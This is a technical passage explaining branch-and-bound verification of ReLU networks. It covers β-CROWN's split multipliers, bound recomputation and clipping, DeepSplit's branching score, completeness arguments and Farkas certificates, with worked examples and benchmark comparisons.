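where A now holds one coefficient for each of the n inputs. Wang and colleagues prove the general statement by induction over the layers. A condensed formula in their appendix omits the term βᵀ·S·b, which their theorem includes and which matters whenever a split neuron has a non-zero constant.

The only addition to CROWN is the term βᵀ·S in the second step. Setting every β to 0 gives CROWN's bound, and for fixed β the amount of computation grows with network size as it does in CROWN.

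The second step rests on weak duality. For a given point, the maximum of βᵀ·S·z over all β ≥ 0 is 0 if the point satisfies the split constraints and infinite if it does not. The constrained minimum therefore equals a minimum over points of a maximum over β. Moving the maximum outside the minimum can lower this value but never raise it. Wang and colleagues make this swap at every layer, so the inner problem is just a minimum over the input box.

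For the lower bound on h1 + h2 in the active child of neuron 1, A is (1, 1), the slopes are 1 and α, and S has the entries −1 and 0. The coefficients of z1 and z2 become 1 − β and α. With β = 1 and α = 0, both are zero, and the bound rises from −2 back to 0. In general, if the split neuron's output has a positive coefficient w, the active child can choose β = (1 − α)w, and the inactive child β = αw. Both choices give z the coefficient αw, the same as the parent's lower line with slope α. A negative coefficient needs no correction from β, because the exact line never lies above the parent's upper edge between l and u.

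The multiplier of a deeper neuron passes through the relaxation of the layers before it. In the active child of neuron 3, f = 0.3 − h3 has the coefficient −1, the slope is 1 and the sign is −1, so z3 gets the coefficient −1 − β. Substituting z3 = h1 + h2 − 2.5 and the upper lines of neurons 1 and 2 gives

f ≥ 0.3 − (1 + β)(x1 − 0.5),

whose minimum is 0.3 − 0.5(1 + β). The best choice is β = 0, which gives the bound of −0.2 that the linear program found. A positive multiplier only hurts here because the relaxed minimiser has z3 = 0.5 and already satisfies the split constraint.

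### Stopping the optimiser early

The verifier now tunes both the slopes α, which lie between 0 and 1, and the multipliers β ≥ 0. It uses gradient ascent on the bound and clips any value that leaves its allowed range. As long as the lines of the relaxation stay fixed, the bound is concave in β, so the search over β cannot get stuck at a poor local optimum.

The verifier can also stop the search after any step, because every allowed choice of α and β gives a valid bound. It has a proof for the subproblem as soon as the bound reaches zero. Wang and colleagues run 20 steps with Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks. The step size for β starts at 0.05 and shrinks by 2% after each step. With these settings and a start at β = 0, the multiplier in the two-variable example would be about 0.46 after ten steps and the bound about −0.59, which is looser than the optimal −0.5 but still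 valid. By contrast, an algorithm that approaches the minimum through feasible points has only an upper estimate of the minimum until it finishes, and an upper estimate cannot prove the subproblem.

*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses the same sign matrix and multipliers in another verifier, and adds a second set of multipliers for constraints that link several neurons. Its bounds are also valid for any non-negative multipliers. If the split constraints contradict one another, the bound can grow without limit as β increases, so the verifier can recognise that the subproblem is empty.

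### Why the best multipliers match the linear program

Wang and colleagues prove that, when the intermediate bounds are fixed, the highest bound over all α and β equals the optimum of the linear program with triangle relaxations and split constraints. Their proof uses the dual of that program, which has one multiplier for each constraint.

The triangle of an unstable neuron has two lower edges, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. If their dual multipliers are μ and γ, then the slope in bound propagation is α = γ/(μ + γ). The dual multiplier of a split constraint is β. With this translation, propagation and the dual compute the same number, so the best α and β give the dual's optimum. By strong duality, this optimum equals the minimum of the original linear program. Salman and colleagues had already established the correspondence for problems without splits. *Fast and Complete* points out that, without β, the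 equivalence fails after splits even if α is optimal.

The theorem limits how high the bound can go for each subproblem, and twenty gradient steps will often end somewhat below that limit. The looser bounds are acceptable because a verifier can compute many of them at once on a GPU, whereas a linear programming solver typically handles subproblems one by one.

### How propagation can beat a linear program

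The equivalence between bound propagation and the linear program assumes fixed intermediate bounds l and u. The linear program must fix them because the upper edge h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) is not linear when l and u are variables. Bound propagation computes l and u with the same kind of backward pass as the final bound, so they depend on the slopes and multipliers. The verifier can therefore follow the gradient of the final bound through l and u, which shrinks the triangle relaxations during optimisation.

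*Fast and Complete* shows this effect on one problem. Its optimised propagation soon gave tighter bounds than a linear program that used quickly computed intermediate bounds. A linear program that used the optimised intermediate bounds gave slightly tighter bounds than propagation. So propagation beats the linear program only when the program uses looser triangle relaxations.

Wang and colleagues compared bound propagation with linear programming before any splitting, on 200 images for each of seven networks. On a network for handwritten digits, the linear program with CROWN's intermediate bounds certified 3.5% of the images, in 22 seconds on average. Propagation with optimised intermediate bounds certified 14% in 2.7 seconds. The linear program with the same optimised bounds also certified 14%, but took 40 seconds. On the six CIFAR-10 networks, propagation with optimised bounds certified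 at most one percentage point more images than the linear program with CROWN's bounds. With the same intermediate bounds, propagation and the linear program certified the same share on all seven networks.

Full optimisation takes a lot of computation because each hidden neuron would need its own α and β for every layer before it. With L layers of d neurons, the number of variables grows as L²d². Wang and colleagues share variables among the neurons of a layer, reducing this to L²d. The optimisation is also no longer concave, which can make the bounds looser, but they remain valid.

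Even so, they found that recomputing the intermediate bounds for every subproblem took too much computation. In their experiments, the verifier optimises these bounds once, before the first split, and afterwards updates only those of the split neurons. Inside the search tree, the multipliers therefore improve only the final bound, and the gain over a linear program comes from the tighter triangle relaxations that each child subproblem inherits. Four years later, Zhou and colleagues still described this as standard practice.

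### The comparison with *Fast and Complete*

Wang and colleagues tested β-CROWN inside branch-and-bound on three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a limit of one hour per property. The smallest, called Base, has 3,172 ReLUs. Six of the verifiers in their comparison chose neurons with BaBSR, the quick scoring rule of Bunel and colleagues, and differed mainly in how they computed bounds. Two of the six replace the triangle with a tighter relaxation, and each timed out on 7% of the Base properties. The table shows the other four:

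| Bounding method, Base network | Uses split constraints | Average time | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | yes | 2,368 s | 36% |
| Lagrangian decomposition on a GPU | yes | 808 s | 20% |
| *Fast and Complete* | no | 695 s | 17% |
| β-CROWN | yes | 226 s | 6% |

Using the split constraints is not enough on its own to keep timeouts low. The linear program uses them exactly but is slow. Lagrangian decomposition, which solves the relaxed problem one layer at a time and uses multipliers to make neighbouring layers agree, can reach the same bounds as the linear program but typically needs hundreds of iterations. *Fast and Complete* leaves out the constraints and still had fewer timeouts than either. On the other two networks, its timeout rates were 9% and 1%, compared with 3% and 0% for β-CROWN with the same branching rule.

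The results also depend on optimising the slopes, not just on fast propagation. In an experiment in *Fast and Complete* on easy properties of the Base network, propagation in large GPU batches with fixed slopes took 587 seconds on average, compared with 522 seconds for the baseline based on linear programming. Optimising the slopes as well reduced the average to 12 seconds.

The drop from 17% to 6% does not isolate β's contribution, because the two systems differ in other ways. *Fast and Complete* shares one set of slopes between the intermediate and final bounds, and takes 10 gradient steps per subproblem instead of 20. It also uses a linear programming solver once 12,000 subproblems are open, while β-CROWN never does. In the original experiments, *Fast and Complete* ran on an older graphics card (a GTX 1080 Ti, against an RTX 3090) with batches of 400 subproblems instead of 1,024. According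 to a footnote to Wang and colleagues' results, most baseline figures came from the developers of those tools, so the times probably come from different machines. β-CROWN examined more branches on average on the Base network, so a smaller tree cannot fully explain its shorter times.

Hardware is unlikely to account for most of the gap. With filtered smart branching instead of BaBSR, β-CROWN timed out on 3% of the Base properties on the GPU and 4% on a single processor core.

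A fairer test switches β off within the same program. Wang and colleagues did this to imitate *Fast and Complete*, and note that the imitation performs better than the original because it optimises more slopes. They used the same seven networks and 200 images as before and stopped each run after three minutes. With β on, the verifier certified 2.5 to 8.5 percentage points more images on six networks and the same number on the seventh. The largest gain was from 33% to 41.5%. They do not state whether the imitation also used filtered smart branching, so part of the gain could still come from the choice of neurons. A separate experiment on the Base, Wide and Deep networks also suggests that β helps, since optimising it had a greater effect than optimising α.

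## How a split tightens and stabilises other neurons

In the β-CROWN experiments, a split changed only the split neuron's intermediate bounds, and all other neurons kept their bounds from before the search. Those bounds remain valid in every subproblem, because a child contains only inputs that its parent contained, but they are often wider than necessary. If the verifier recomputes the bounds inside the child, it can shrink the triangles of neurons it has not split. Some of these neurons become stable, so the verifier never has to split them in that part of the search tree. Each neuron stabilised this way halves the worst-case number of subproblems below that point.

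### Forward through the exact neuron

In both children of a split, an exact line replaces the neuron's triangle relaxation. Neurons in later layers use this neuron's output in their weighted sums, so their ranges no longer include its relaxation error.

In the running example, the lines for neurons 1 and 2 give z3 ≤ x1 − 0.5 before any split, so z3 can be as high as 0.5 and neuron 3 is unstable. In the inactive child of neuron 1, h1 is 0 and only neuron 2 still has a triangle. Its upper edge, h2 ≤ z2/2 + 1, gives

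z3 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 − 1.5,

which is at most −0.5 on the box. Neuron 3 is now stable and inactive, so f equals 0.3 throughout this child.

The split does not help in the active child. The relaxed sum h1 + h2 can still reach 3 there, as it could before, so z3 can still reach 0.5.

The forward route changes bounds only in layers after the split neuron, so it cannot affect neuron 2, which is in the same layer as neuron 1, or any earlier neuron.

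### Through the input

The split constraint also rules out some inputs. Every pre-activation depends on the input, so this can narrow the range of neurons in any layer, including the split neuron's own layer and earlier layers.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of two neurons in one layer:

x1 in [−1, 2], x2 in [−2, 1]
z1 = x1 − 7·x2 + 6
z2 = 5·x1 − x2 − 7
f = h1 − h2

The initial bounds are [−2, 22] for z1 and [−13, 5] for z2, so both neurons are unstable. In the inactive child of a split on neuron 1, the constraint z1 ≤ 0 means x1 + 6 ≤ 7·x2. Since x1 is at least −1, x2 is at least 5/7, and since x2 is at most 1, x1 is at most 1. On this smaller box, z2 is at most 5 − 5/7 − 7, or about −2.7. Neuron 2 is therefore inactive throughout this child, so f is 0 and the proof for this child is complete.

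The same route can work backward through the layers. In the running example, take the active child of neuron 3. Any input with z3 ≥ 0 must satisfy x1 − 0.5 ≥ 0, because x1 − 0.5 is an upper bound on z3. So x1 lies in [0.5, 1], and the ranges of z1 and z2 shrink from [−2, 2] to [−0.5, 2]. The largest gap in each of their triangles falls from 1 to 0.4, and the upper edges become h ≤ 0.8·z + 0.4. Adding the two edges gives

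h1 + h2 ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4.

But z3 ≥ 0 requires h1 + h2 to be at least 2.5, so no input satisfies the constraint and the child is empty. A verifier can close the subproblem without detecting that it is empty, because setting h3 = z3 gives f = 2.8 − (h1 + h2) ≥ 0.4. With the original bounds for neurons 1 and 2, the lower bound on f for this child was −0.2.

If the intermediate bounds stay fixed, split multipliers leave the triangle relaxations of the other neurons at their original size, so they do not replace recomputing those bounds after a split.

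### The complete search trees of the running example

The choice of which bounds to recompute greatly affects the size of the search tree, even with three neurons. Suppose first that the verifier recomputes the bounds of later layers after every split, and splits neuron 1 first. It proves the inactive child immediately because neuron 3 becomes stable. The bound for the active child stays at −0.2, so the verifier splits that child on neuron 2. In both new children, h1 + h2 is at most 2, so z3 is at most −0.5 and f is 0.3. The tree has five nodes, and the verifier never splits neuron 3.

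Now suppose the verifier keeps the initial bounds [−2.5, 0.5] for z3. In the inactive child of neuron 1, the relaxed problem still gives z3 ≤ −0.5, but it must use the old upper edge h3 ≤ (z3 + 2.5)/6. This allows h3 = 1/3, which makes the lower bound on f equal to 0.3 − 1/3, about −0.033. The verification fails only because of the old triangle relaxation, which is unnecessary in this child because z3 is always negative and h3 is therefore exactly 0.

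The verifier must therefore split this child on neuron 3, which closes both halves. In the active child of neuron 1, splitting on neuron 2 gives two children whose bounds are also −0.033, so each needs a split on neuron 3. The finished tree has 11 nodes: the root, two children, two nodes below each of those, and four more at the bottom.

Splitting in a different order makes the tree smaller. If the verifier splits the active child on neuron 3 before neuron 2, the tree has nine nodes. If it splits on neuron 3 at the root, it proves the inactive half immediately, and only the active half needs splits on neurons 1 and 2. That tree has seven nodes, the fewest possible with fixed bounds.

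| Other neurons' bounds | Order of splits | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Kept from the root | 1, then 2 before 3 in the active child | 11 |
| Kept from the root | 1, then 3 before 2 in the active child | 9 |
| Kept from the root | 3, then 1, then 2 | 7 |
| Recomputed in later layers | 1, then 2 | 5 |
| Recomputed in all layers | 3 | 3 |

In the last row, one split on neuron 3 is enough because it tightens neurons 1 and 2 through the input route from the previous subsection.

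The best neuron to split first also depends on which bounds the verifier recomputes. If the bounds stay fixed, it is neuron 3. If the verifier updates only the bounds of later layers, it is neuron 1 or, by symmetry, neuron 2, because neuron 3 has no later hidden layer whose bounds could tighten.

### Choosing a split for its effect on later neurons

A rule for choosing splits should therefore consider the neurons that a split will tighten as well as the error it removes directly. *DEEPSPLIT* (Henriksen and Lomuscio, 2021) presents such a rule. Its verifier, also called DeepSplit, propagates bounds by carrying one linear equation forward through the layers, with a separate error term for each relaxed neuron it has passed. These terms let the verifier calculate how much each earlier neuron loosens the bound at any later neuron or output.

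They distinguish three effects of a split. The direct effect is that the split neuron's error term becomes zero everywhere downstream. The indirect effect is that later neurons get tighter bounds and hence smaller triangles, which reduces their error terms. The propagation effect is that the linear equation now passes through the exact line instead of the relaxed lower line. The score ignores the propagation effect because their experiments suggested that it matters little in ReLU networks.

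The direct score of a neuron is the amount its error adds to the bound that the verifier wants to improve. The total score also includes a share of the score of every neuron m in a later hidden layer:

score(n) = direct(n) + sum over m of share(n, m) · score(m)

The share estimates what fraction of m's error would disappear if the verifier split n. Let e be the error n contributes at m. If e is positive, splitting n should lower m's upper bound u by about e, and m becomes stable when u reaches 0, so the share is e/u. If e is negative, the split raises the lower bound l, and the share is e/l. The verifier starts at the last hidden layer, where there is no indirect effect, and works backward, so it needs only one pass over numbers already computed during propagation.

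The running example shows why the second term matters. If each neuron has a lower line parallel to its upper edge, the error of neuron 1 is 1. Neuron 3 passes on a sixth of that error, so the direct score of neuron 1 is 1/6. The error of neuron 3 is 5/12, which is also its total score. A rule based only on direct effects would split neuron 3 first, and a verifier that updates only later layers would then need seven nodes.

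To include the indirect effect, the rule divides the error of 1 that neuron 1 adds to z3 by neuron 3's upper bound of 0.5. This gives a share of 2, so neuron 1 scores 1/6 + 2 · 5/12 = 1. A share above 1 makes no sense as a fraction, but the formula does not cap it. With a cap at 1, neuron 1 would score 7/12, which is still higher than neuron 3's score. The rule therefore splits neuron 1 first and neuron 2 next, which gives the tree with five nodes.

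DeepSplit recomputes bounds only for the layers after the split neuron. This loses nothing because its propagation uses the neuron's exact line but not the half-space. DeepSplit uses the half-space later, in a linear program that searches for possible counterexamples. The program represents each relaxed neuron's error with a single variable between 0 and 1, which appears in both the split constraints and the bound on the output, so it must use the same error value in both places. An earlier encoding put the worst-case error into each split constraint.

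To separate the contributions, Henriksen and Lomuscio switched off one technique at a time on a network for handwritten digits with two layers of 256 neurons:

| Setting | Cases solved | Time | Mean branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 75 | 31.6 s | 8,643 |
| Direct effect only | 75 | 429.9 s | 174,040 |
| Worst-case errors in the split constraints | 75 | 184.7 s | 82,966 |
| One of the two propagation methods switched off | 72 | 5,568.3 s | 1,470,569 |

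When the verifier chose splits without scoring their indirect effect on later neurons, it explored 20 times as many branches and took nearly 14 times as long to solve the same number of cases. This is strong evidence for scoring that effect, but it comes from one small network. Removing the second propagation method, which supplies tighter intermediate bounds, caused the largest increase, so the quality of these bounds mattered even more than the choice of which neuron to split.

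With a limit of 30 minutes per case, DeepSplit was 90 and 157 times as fast as its two strongest CPU-based competitors on fully connected networks, and 7.4 and 12.3 times as fast on convolutional ones. These speed-ups compare each tool's fastest cases, which may differ between tools. On the convolutional networks, ERAN in its complete mode proved more cases safe than DeepSplit, 251 against 240, but was much slower overall and found only 3 counterexamples to DeepSplit's 42. The experiments left out verifiers that make considerable use of GPUs.

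### Why many verifiers keep the initial bounds

Recomputing bounds after each split is an established idea. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes branch-and-bound as alternating between splitting and tightening bounds, where the tightening after each split limits how fast the tree grows. However, verifiers in the β-CROWN family generally skip this step because of the computation it requires.

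The verifier needs a lower and an upper bound for each unstable neuron, and each of these intermediate bounds takes its own backward pass. Zhou and colleagues point out that hidden neurons typically outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude. In their example, a network has layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable. Recomputing all intermediate bounds can take 10 seconds per subproblem.

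For comparison, β-CROWN took an average of about 9 seconds and 2,100 subproblems to verify a property on a benchmark of residual networks, or roughly 4 milliseconds per subproblem. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the networks differ and β-CROWN processes subproblems in large batches. Still, the gap is so wide that repeating the full propagation would save time only if it removed almost the entire search tree.

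A verifier can put more work into the initial bounds, since every subproblem inherits them. On some small fully connected networks, Wang and colleagues spent up to 80% of the time budget computing intermediate bounds by mixed integer programming before the first split. They found the tighter bounds helpful, but mixed integer programming is too slow for this on large networks.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) adds a tighter bound calculation, with its own additional multipliers, to the branch-and-bound framework of α,β-CROWN. It also saves computation by optimising these multipliers once at the root of the tree and keeping them fixed throughout the search.

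### Turning splits into constraints on the input

Clip-and-Verify, the method of Zhou and colleagues, lies between fixed bounds and full recomputation. It uses the input route, and it relies on something that bound propagation has already produced. When the verifier computes the initial bounds of a neuron, it also obtains two linear functions of the input, one that never exceeds z and one that z never exceeds:

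lower(x) ≤ z ≤ upper(x).

Plain bound propagation needs these functions only to find l and u, but Clip-and-Verify stores them. If a split then sets z ≥ 0, every input in the child must satisfy upper(x) ≥ 0, and if it sets z ≤ 0, every input must satisfy lower(x) ≤ 0. For a neuron in the first layer, both functions equal z, so the new condition is the split constraint itself. For a deeper neuron, the condition is weaker than the constraint, but it is safe because it excludes only inputs that violate the constraint. In the running example, the step from z3 ≥ 0 to x1 ≥ 0.5 uses one of these weaker conditions.

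The verifier now has a linear inequality a·x + c ≤ 0 for every split on the path to the subproblem. It can use these inequalities in two ways.

Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box. To find the new limit for one coordinate, the verifier sets every other coordinate to the end of its range that makes the inequality easiest to satisfy, then solves for that coordinate. This gives a new upper limit if the coordinate's coefficient is positive and a new lower limit if it is negative. The verifier keeps the new limit only if it is tighter than the old one. For a single inequality, the resulting box is the smallest that contains all the remaining points, and the work grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. With several inequalities, the verifier handles them in parallel and keeps the tightest limit for each coordinate. Applying them one after another can give a smaller box but cannot run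 in parallel.

It then computes the minima and maxima of all neurons' stored linear functions over the smaller box. This updates the bounds of the whole network without another backward pass. The update takes 0.3 seconds in the network for which full propagation takes 10 seconds per subproblem.

Complete clipping works on one neuron at a time, minimising or maximising its stored linear function directly under the split inequalities, without first shrinking the box. For one inequality, the exact optimum again requires only a single multiplier, which takes little more than a sort to find. In the two-neuron example above, the verifier maximises 5·x1 − x2 − 7 subject to x1 − 7·x2 + 6 ≤ 0. The upper bound on z2 is 5 when the multiplier β is 0, falls to 13/7 at β = 1/7 and to −3 at β = 5, and then rises again. The exact upper bound is therefore −3, compared with about −2.7 from the clipped box.

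Both methods stabilise neuron 2 in this example, but Zhou and colleagues report a bound on f of −2 with relaxed clipping and 0 with complete clipping. The bounds differ because their calculation leaves neuron 1 unstable after relaxed clipping, with an upper bound of 2. A verifier that also sets h1 = 0, as any phase split does, gets f = 0 with either method.

Clipping one neuron is fast, but a large network has too many neurons to clip them all in every subproblem. The verifier therefore applies complete clipping only to the neurons whose relaxation seems to loosen the bound most, which it ranks using part of the BaBSR score. The other neurons still benefit from the smaller box.

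Clip-and-Verify uses the input route but only part of the forward route, so it misses some of the tightening that full recomputation would give. Its algorithm for phase splits collects the linear functions once, before the search begins, so they keep the old triangles of neurons that the verifier splits later. In the inactive child of neuron 1 in the running example, the stored function for neuron 3 is still x1 − 0.5. The inequality x1 + x2 ≤ 0 allows x1 = 1, so z3 keeps its upper bound of 0.5. Neuron 3 is stable in this child only because h1 is exactly 0, which the stored function does not reflect. But if the verifier splits neuron 3 first, relaxed clipping raises the lower limit of x1 to 0.5, and the proof needs only three nodes.

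### What clipping gains in practice

Zhou and colleagues added clipping to β-CROWN and ran the verifier with and without it on the same hardware, using benchmarks from the annual competition. The table shows four benchmarks where the verifier splits on phases. Each version's subproblem count is an average over the properties it verified.

| Benchmark | Verified, β-CROWN | Verified, with clipping | Upper limit | Subproblems, β-CROWN | Subproblems, with clipping |
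|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20 | 22 | 29 | 30,950 | 20,191 |
| cifar10-resnet | 60 | 63 | 72 | 2,106 | 478 |
| cifar100 | 119 | 126 | 168 | 1,536 | 153 |
| tinyimagenet | 135 | 140 | 157 | 831 | 188 |

The figure of 63 for cifar10-resnet may be one too high, because another table in the paper gives the verified share as 86.11%, which is 62 of 72 properties.

Clipping reduced the average number of subproblems, compared with plain β-CROWN, by 35% on oval22, by 77% on cifar10-resnet and tinyimagenet, and by 90% on cifar100. The averages cover different sets of properties, because the version with clipping also verified some that plain β-CROWN could not. Those extra properties are probably harder than average and need larger trees, so the comparison probably understates the reduction.

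The comparison is cleaner on two convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, where both versions verified the same share of the 200 test images. On one, the average number of subproblems fell by 92%, from 12,621 to 1,037, and the average time fell from 5.26 to 1.35 seconds. On the other, the average number of subproblems fell from 2,066 to 299, and the average time fell from 1.25 to 0.62 seconds. Across seven smaller networks, including these two, the reduction in subproblems ranged from 12% to 92%.

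The reduction of up to 96% reported in the abstract comes from the lsnc benchmark, where the verifier splits the input box into smaller boxes instead of splitting on phases. Complete clipping reduced the total number of subproblems on this benchmark from about 142 million to 5.3 million. The inequalities here come from the bound on the output, which the verifier uses to remove the part of each box that it has already proved safe.

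A smaller tree does not always mean a faster proof. On tinyimagenet, the average time per verified property rose from 8.65 to 9.48 seconds, although the trees were much smaller and the version with clipping verified only five more properties. Zhou and colleagues measured this trade-off on another convolutional network by varying how many neurons per layer get complete clipping:

| Neurons per layer | Verified | Mean subproblems | Mean time |
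|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain β-CROWN) | 84 | 6,109 | 4.20 s |
| 20 | 86 | 4,462 | 4.24 s |
| 50 | 86 | 4,373 | 4.83 s |
| All | 85 | 1,882 | 8.23 s |

Tightening every neuron removed more than two thirds of the subproblems but nearly doubled the time, and one property timed out. The paper claims that selecting which neurons to tighten saves up to 19% of the time in this experiment, but the averages show about the same time, with two more properties verified.

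The number of neurons clipped matters more than which ones are chosen. On tinyimagenet, clipping the 20 highest-ranked neurons in each layer averaged 342 subproblems and 15.1 seconds, compared with 381 subproblems and 18.1 seconds for 20 random neurons. Clipping all neurons reduced the count to 278 but took 22.7 seconds. On cifar100, clipping all neurons instead of the 20 highest-ranked also reduced the count, from 640 to 521, but increased the time from 24.3 to 36.5 seconds.

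## Why splitting on phases always ends with an answer

Tighter bounds keep the search tree small, but a complete verifier must finish even when its bounds are loose and it splits unhelpful neurons. Phase splitting guarantees this because a network has finitely many ReLUs, and once all their phases are fixed, none of them needs to be approximated. The guarantee holds only if the verifier takes the split constraints into account at the end of each branch, which fast verifiers can easily fail to do.

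### Counting the splits

The argument has four premises.

1. The network has finitely many ReLUs, so the original problem has a finite number U of unstable neurons.
2. The verifier splits only neurons whose phase is still undecided, so it never splits the same neuron twice on a path from the root to a leaf.
3. Each child keeps the tighter of its own and its parent's intermediate bounds, so a stable neuron stays stable further down the path.
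4. When a subproblem has no undecided neurons left, the verifier solves it exactly.

By premises 2 and 3, every split reduces the number of undecided neurons by at least one, so a path contains at most U splits. Since each split has two children, the tree has at most 2ᵁ leaves and 2·2ᵁ − 1 nodes. By premise 4, the deepest leaves need no further splits. In the running example U is 3, so no tree has more than 15 nodes. The five trees compared earlier had between 3 and 11 nodes.

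Premise 3 affects only the size of the limit. Without it, looser recalculated bounds could make a stable neuron unstable again, and the verifier might have to split it. The search would still end, because no path can contain more splits than the network has ReLUs. Likewise, a poor splitting rule makes the tree larger but never infinite.

The work on each subproblem must also end. Bunel and colleagues note that the repairs in Reluplex are not guaranteed to converge, because repairing one constraint can violate another. Splitting prevents an endless loop because, in the worst case, Reluplex splits on every combination of phases, and each remaining subproblem is a simple linear program.

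### A leaf with every phase fixed

A network with a single input shows why premise 4 can hold. Let x lie in [−1, 1] and let

za = x
zb = x − 0.5
f = 2·ha − hb − x + 0.1

An extra neuron that is always active can carry x to the output layer. The true minimum of f is 0.1, at x = 0, so the property f ≥ 0 holds. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.15, so the verifier has to split.

With every phase fixed, f and all the pre-activations are linear functions of the input plus a constant, so each phase imposes a linear inequality on the input. The inputs that belong to the leaf therefore form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, which is the input box cut by one half-space for each split. The example has four such leaves:

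| Neuron a | Neuron b | Inputs in the leaf | f in the leaf | Minimum in the leaf | Minimum over the whole box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 0.5 | x + 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | 0.1 − x | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| inactive | active | none | 0.6 − 2x | none | −1.4 |

A linear program can minimise f over the leaf's polyhedron, and the result always shows whether the leaf contains a counterexample. If the minimum is zero or more, it contains none. If the minimum is negative, the solver returns an input that attains it. That input satisfies all the phase conditions, so the network computes the same negative value for it, and the input is a real counterexample. If no input satisfies the constraints, the leaf is empty and the verifier discards it.

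In the example, the smallest leaf minimum is 0.1, which is exactly the network's true minimum.

### Boundary inputs and a minimum of exactly zero

Wang and colleagues define the inactive child by z < 0, while Bunel and colleagues use z ≤ 0. Linear programs allow only non-strict inequalities, so in practice the children overlap at z = 0. This overlap is harmless, even if one child contains only inputs with z = 0, because the other child also contains them.

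If the minimum of f is exactly zero, the verdict depends on how the property is defined. The property holds if it requires only f ≥ 0. Bunel and colleagues require f > 0, so an input where f is zero is a counterexample. An exact linear program can decide either version. Wang and colleagues also require f > 0, but they discard a subproblem once its lower bound reaches zero, so when the minimum is zero their proof establishes only f ≥ 0.

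Splitting the input box instead of the phases doesn't guarantee an answer when the true minimum is zero. A verifier can always halve a box again, and the lower bound can keep approaching zero from below without reaching it. The general branch-and-bound loop of Bunel and colleagues therefore stops when the upper and lower bounds differ by less than a small tolerance.

### Where plain bound propagation gets stuck

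Plain CROWN ignores the split constraints, so it computes the values in the last column of the table. For the leaf with a active and b inactive, the value is −0.9, at x = −1. This input is outside the leaf, and the real network's output there is 1.1. Premise 4 has failed, and the verifier has no proof, no counterexample, and no neuron left to split.

Keeping the better of the parent's bound and the child's does not help here, because the root's bound of −0.15 is also negative. If the verifier splits neuron b first, optimised slopes for neuron a give bounds of 0.1 and 0.6 in the two children, which completes the proof. But a complete verifier has to succeed whatever the order of splits.

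*Fast and Complete* pointed out this gap. Earlier work had usually assumed that branch-and-bound is complete as long as the bounds are sound and the verifier considers every subproblem. The paper traces the failure to the lack of a feasibility check, which tests whether any point satisfies all the split constraints. Its verifier calls a linear programming solver only when needed. In the example, a feasibility check would settle only the last of the three leaves with negative bounds. The other two contain inputs, so the verifier must also minimise f over each leaf's region, which the same linear program can do.

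Shrinking the input box, as Clip-and-Verify does, would fix this example because it has only one input. With more inputs, the smallest box around a polyhedron usually contains points outside the polyhedron, so shrinking the box is not enough in general.

### How multipliers detect an empty leaf

The split multipliers of β-CROWN close the gap in the bound without a linear programming solver. In the leaf where ReLU a is active and ReLU b is inactive, a multiplier β on the constraint x ≥ 0 changes the function to (1 − β)x + 0.1. At β = 1, the bound is 0.1, which is the exact minimum.

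In the empty leaf, the constraints are x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. With multipliers βa and βb, the bound is the minimum over the box of

0.6 − 2x + βa·x − βb(x − 0.5).

If βa = βb + 2, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.6 + 0.5·βb, which grows without limit as βb increases. By linear programming duality, the best bound is infinite whenever no point satisfies the constraints, so the verifier needs no separate test for whether the leaf is empty. It discards the leaf as soon as the bound reaches zero, and here βa = 2 and βb = 0 already give a bound of 0.6.

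Wang and colleagues suggest detecting an empty subproblem by checking whether its lower bound exceeds the known upper bound on the minimum. This comparison shows only that the subproblem cannot contain the global minimum. For example, the leaf with both neurons active has a lower bound of 0.6, which is above f(0) = 0.1, but it is not empty. The verifier can discard such a subproblem whether or not it is empty.

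Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN combined with phase splitting is sound and complete. It is sound because every non-negative choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. For completeness, they consider the leaves where every neuron's phase is fixed. Slopes and intermediate bounds no longer matter there, so the multipliers are the only variables left, and the bound is concave in them. Gradient ascent therefore converges to the best multipliers, and the resulting bound equals the optimum of the linear program.

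The usual 20 gradient steps may not be enough for this. Starting from zero, with the step sizes Wang and colleagues use, the multiplier for neuron a would reach only about 0.83. The bound would then be about −0.07 in the leaf that covers 0 to 0.5 and −0.57 in the empty leaf. Higher in the tree, such a shortfall only leads to extra splits. In a leaf with nothing left to split, the verifier has to keep taking gradient steps, and the proof requires a line search, which chooses the length of each step by testing its effect on the bound.

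Even then, gradient ascent may approach the optimum without reaching it. The published algorithm stops when its lower and upper bounds differ by less than a set tolerance, so it can end without an answer if the true minimum is extremely close to zero.

### A finished tree as a checkable proof

A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check than a counterexample, but a finished search tree can be turned into a proof of that claim. The tree's leaves together cover every input, so the proof only has to show that each leaf contains no counterexample.

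Farkas' lemma provides a compact way of doing this. If a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them with non-negative multipliers yields an impossible statement such as 0 ≤ −1. The multipliers are called a Farkas certificate. For inequalities A·v ≤ b and multipliers λ, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists the conditions to check:

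λ ≥ 0
λᵀA = 0
λᵀb < 0

In the example's empty leaf, adding x ≤ 0 and −x ≤ −0.5 gives 0 ≤ −0.5. For the leaf that covers 0 to 0.5, we assume that a counterexample exists, in the slightly broader form f ≤ 0, which means x ≤ −0.1. Adding the split constraint −x ≤ 0 gives 0 ≤ −0.1. The split constraint has weight 1 in this sum, which is also its best split multiplier in β-CROWN.

The certificates need some care with strict inequalities. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) gives an example in which a counterexample would need z1 + z2 > 1/2. The paper strengthens this condition to z1 + z2 ≥ 7/12 to obtain a Farkas certificate. That certificate doesn't rule out violations with z1 + z2 between 1/2 and 7/12, so the paper also gives a separate, exact certificate for the original claim.

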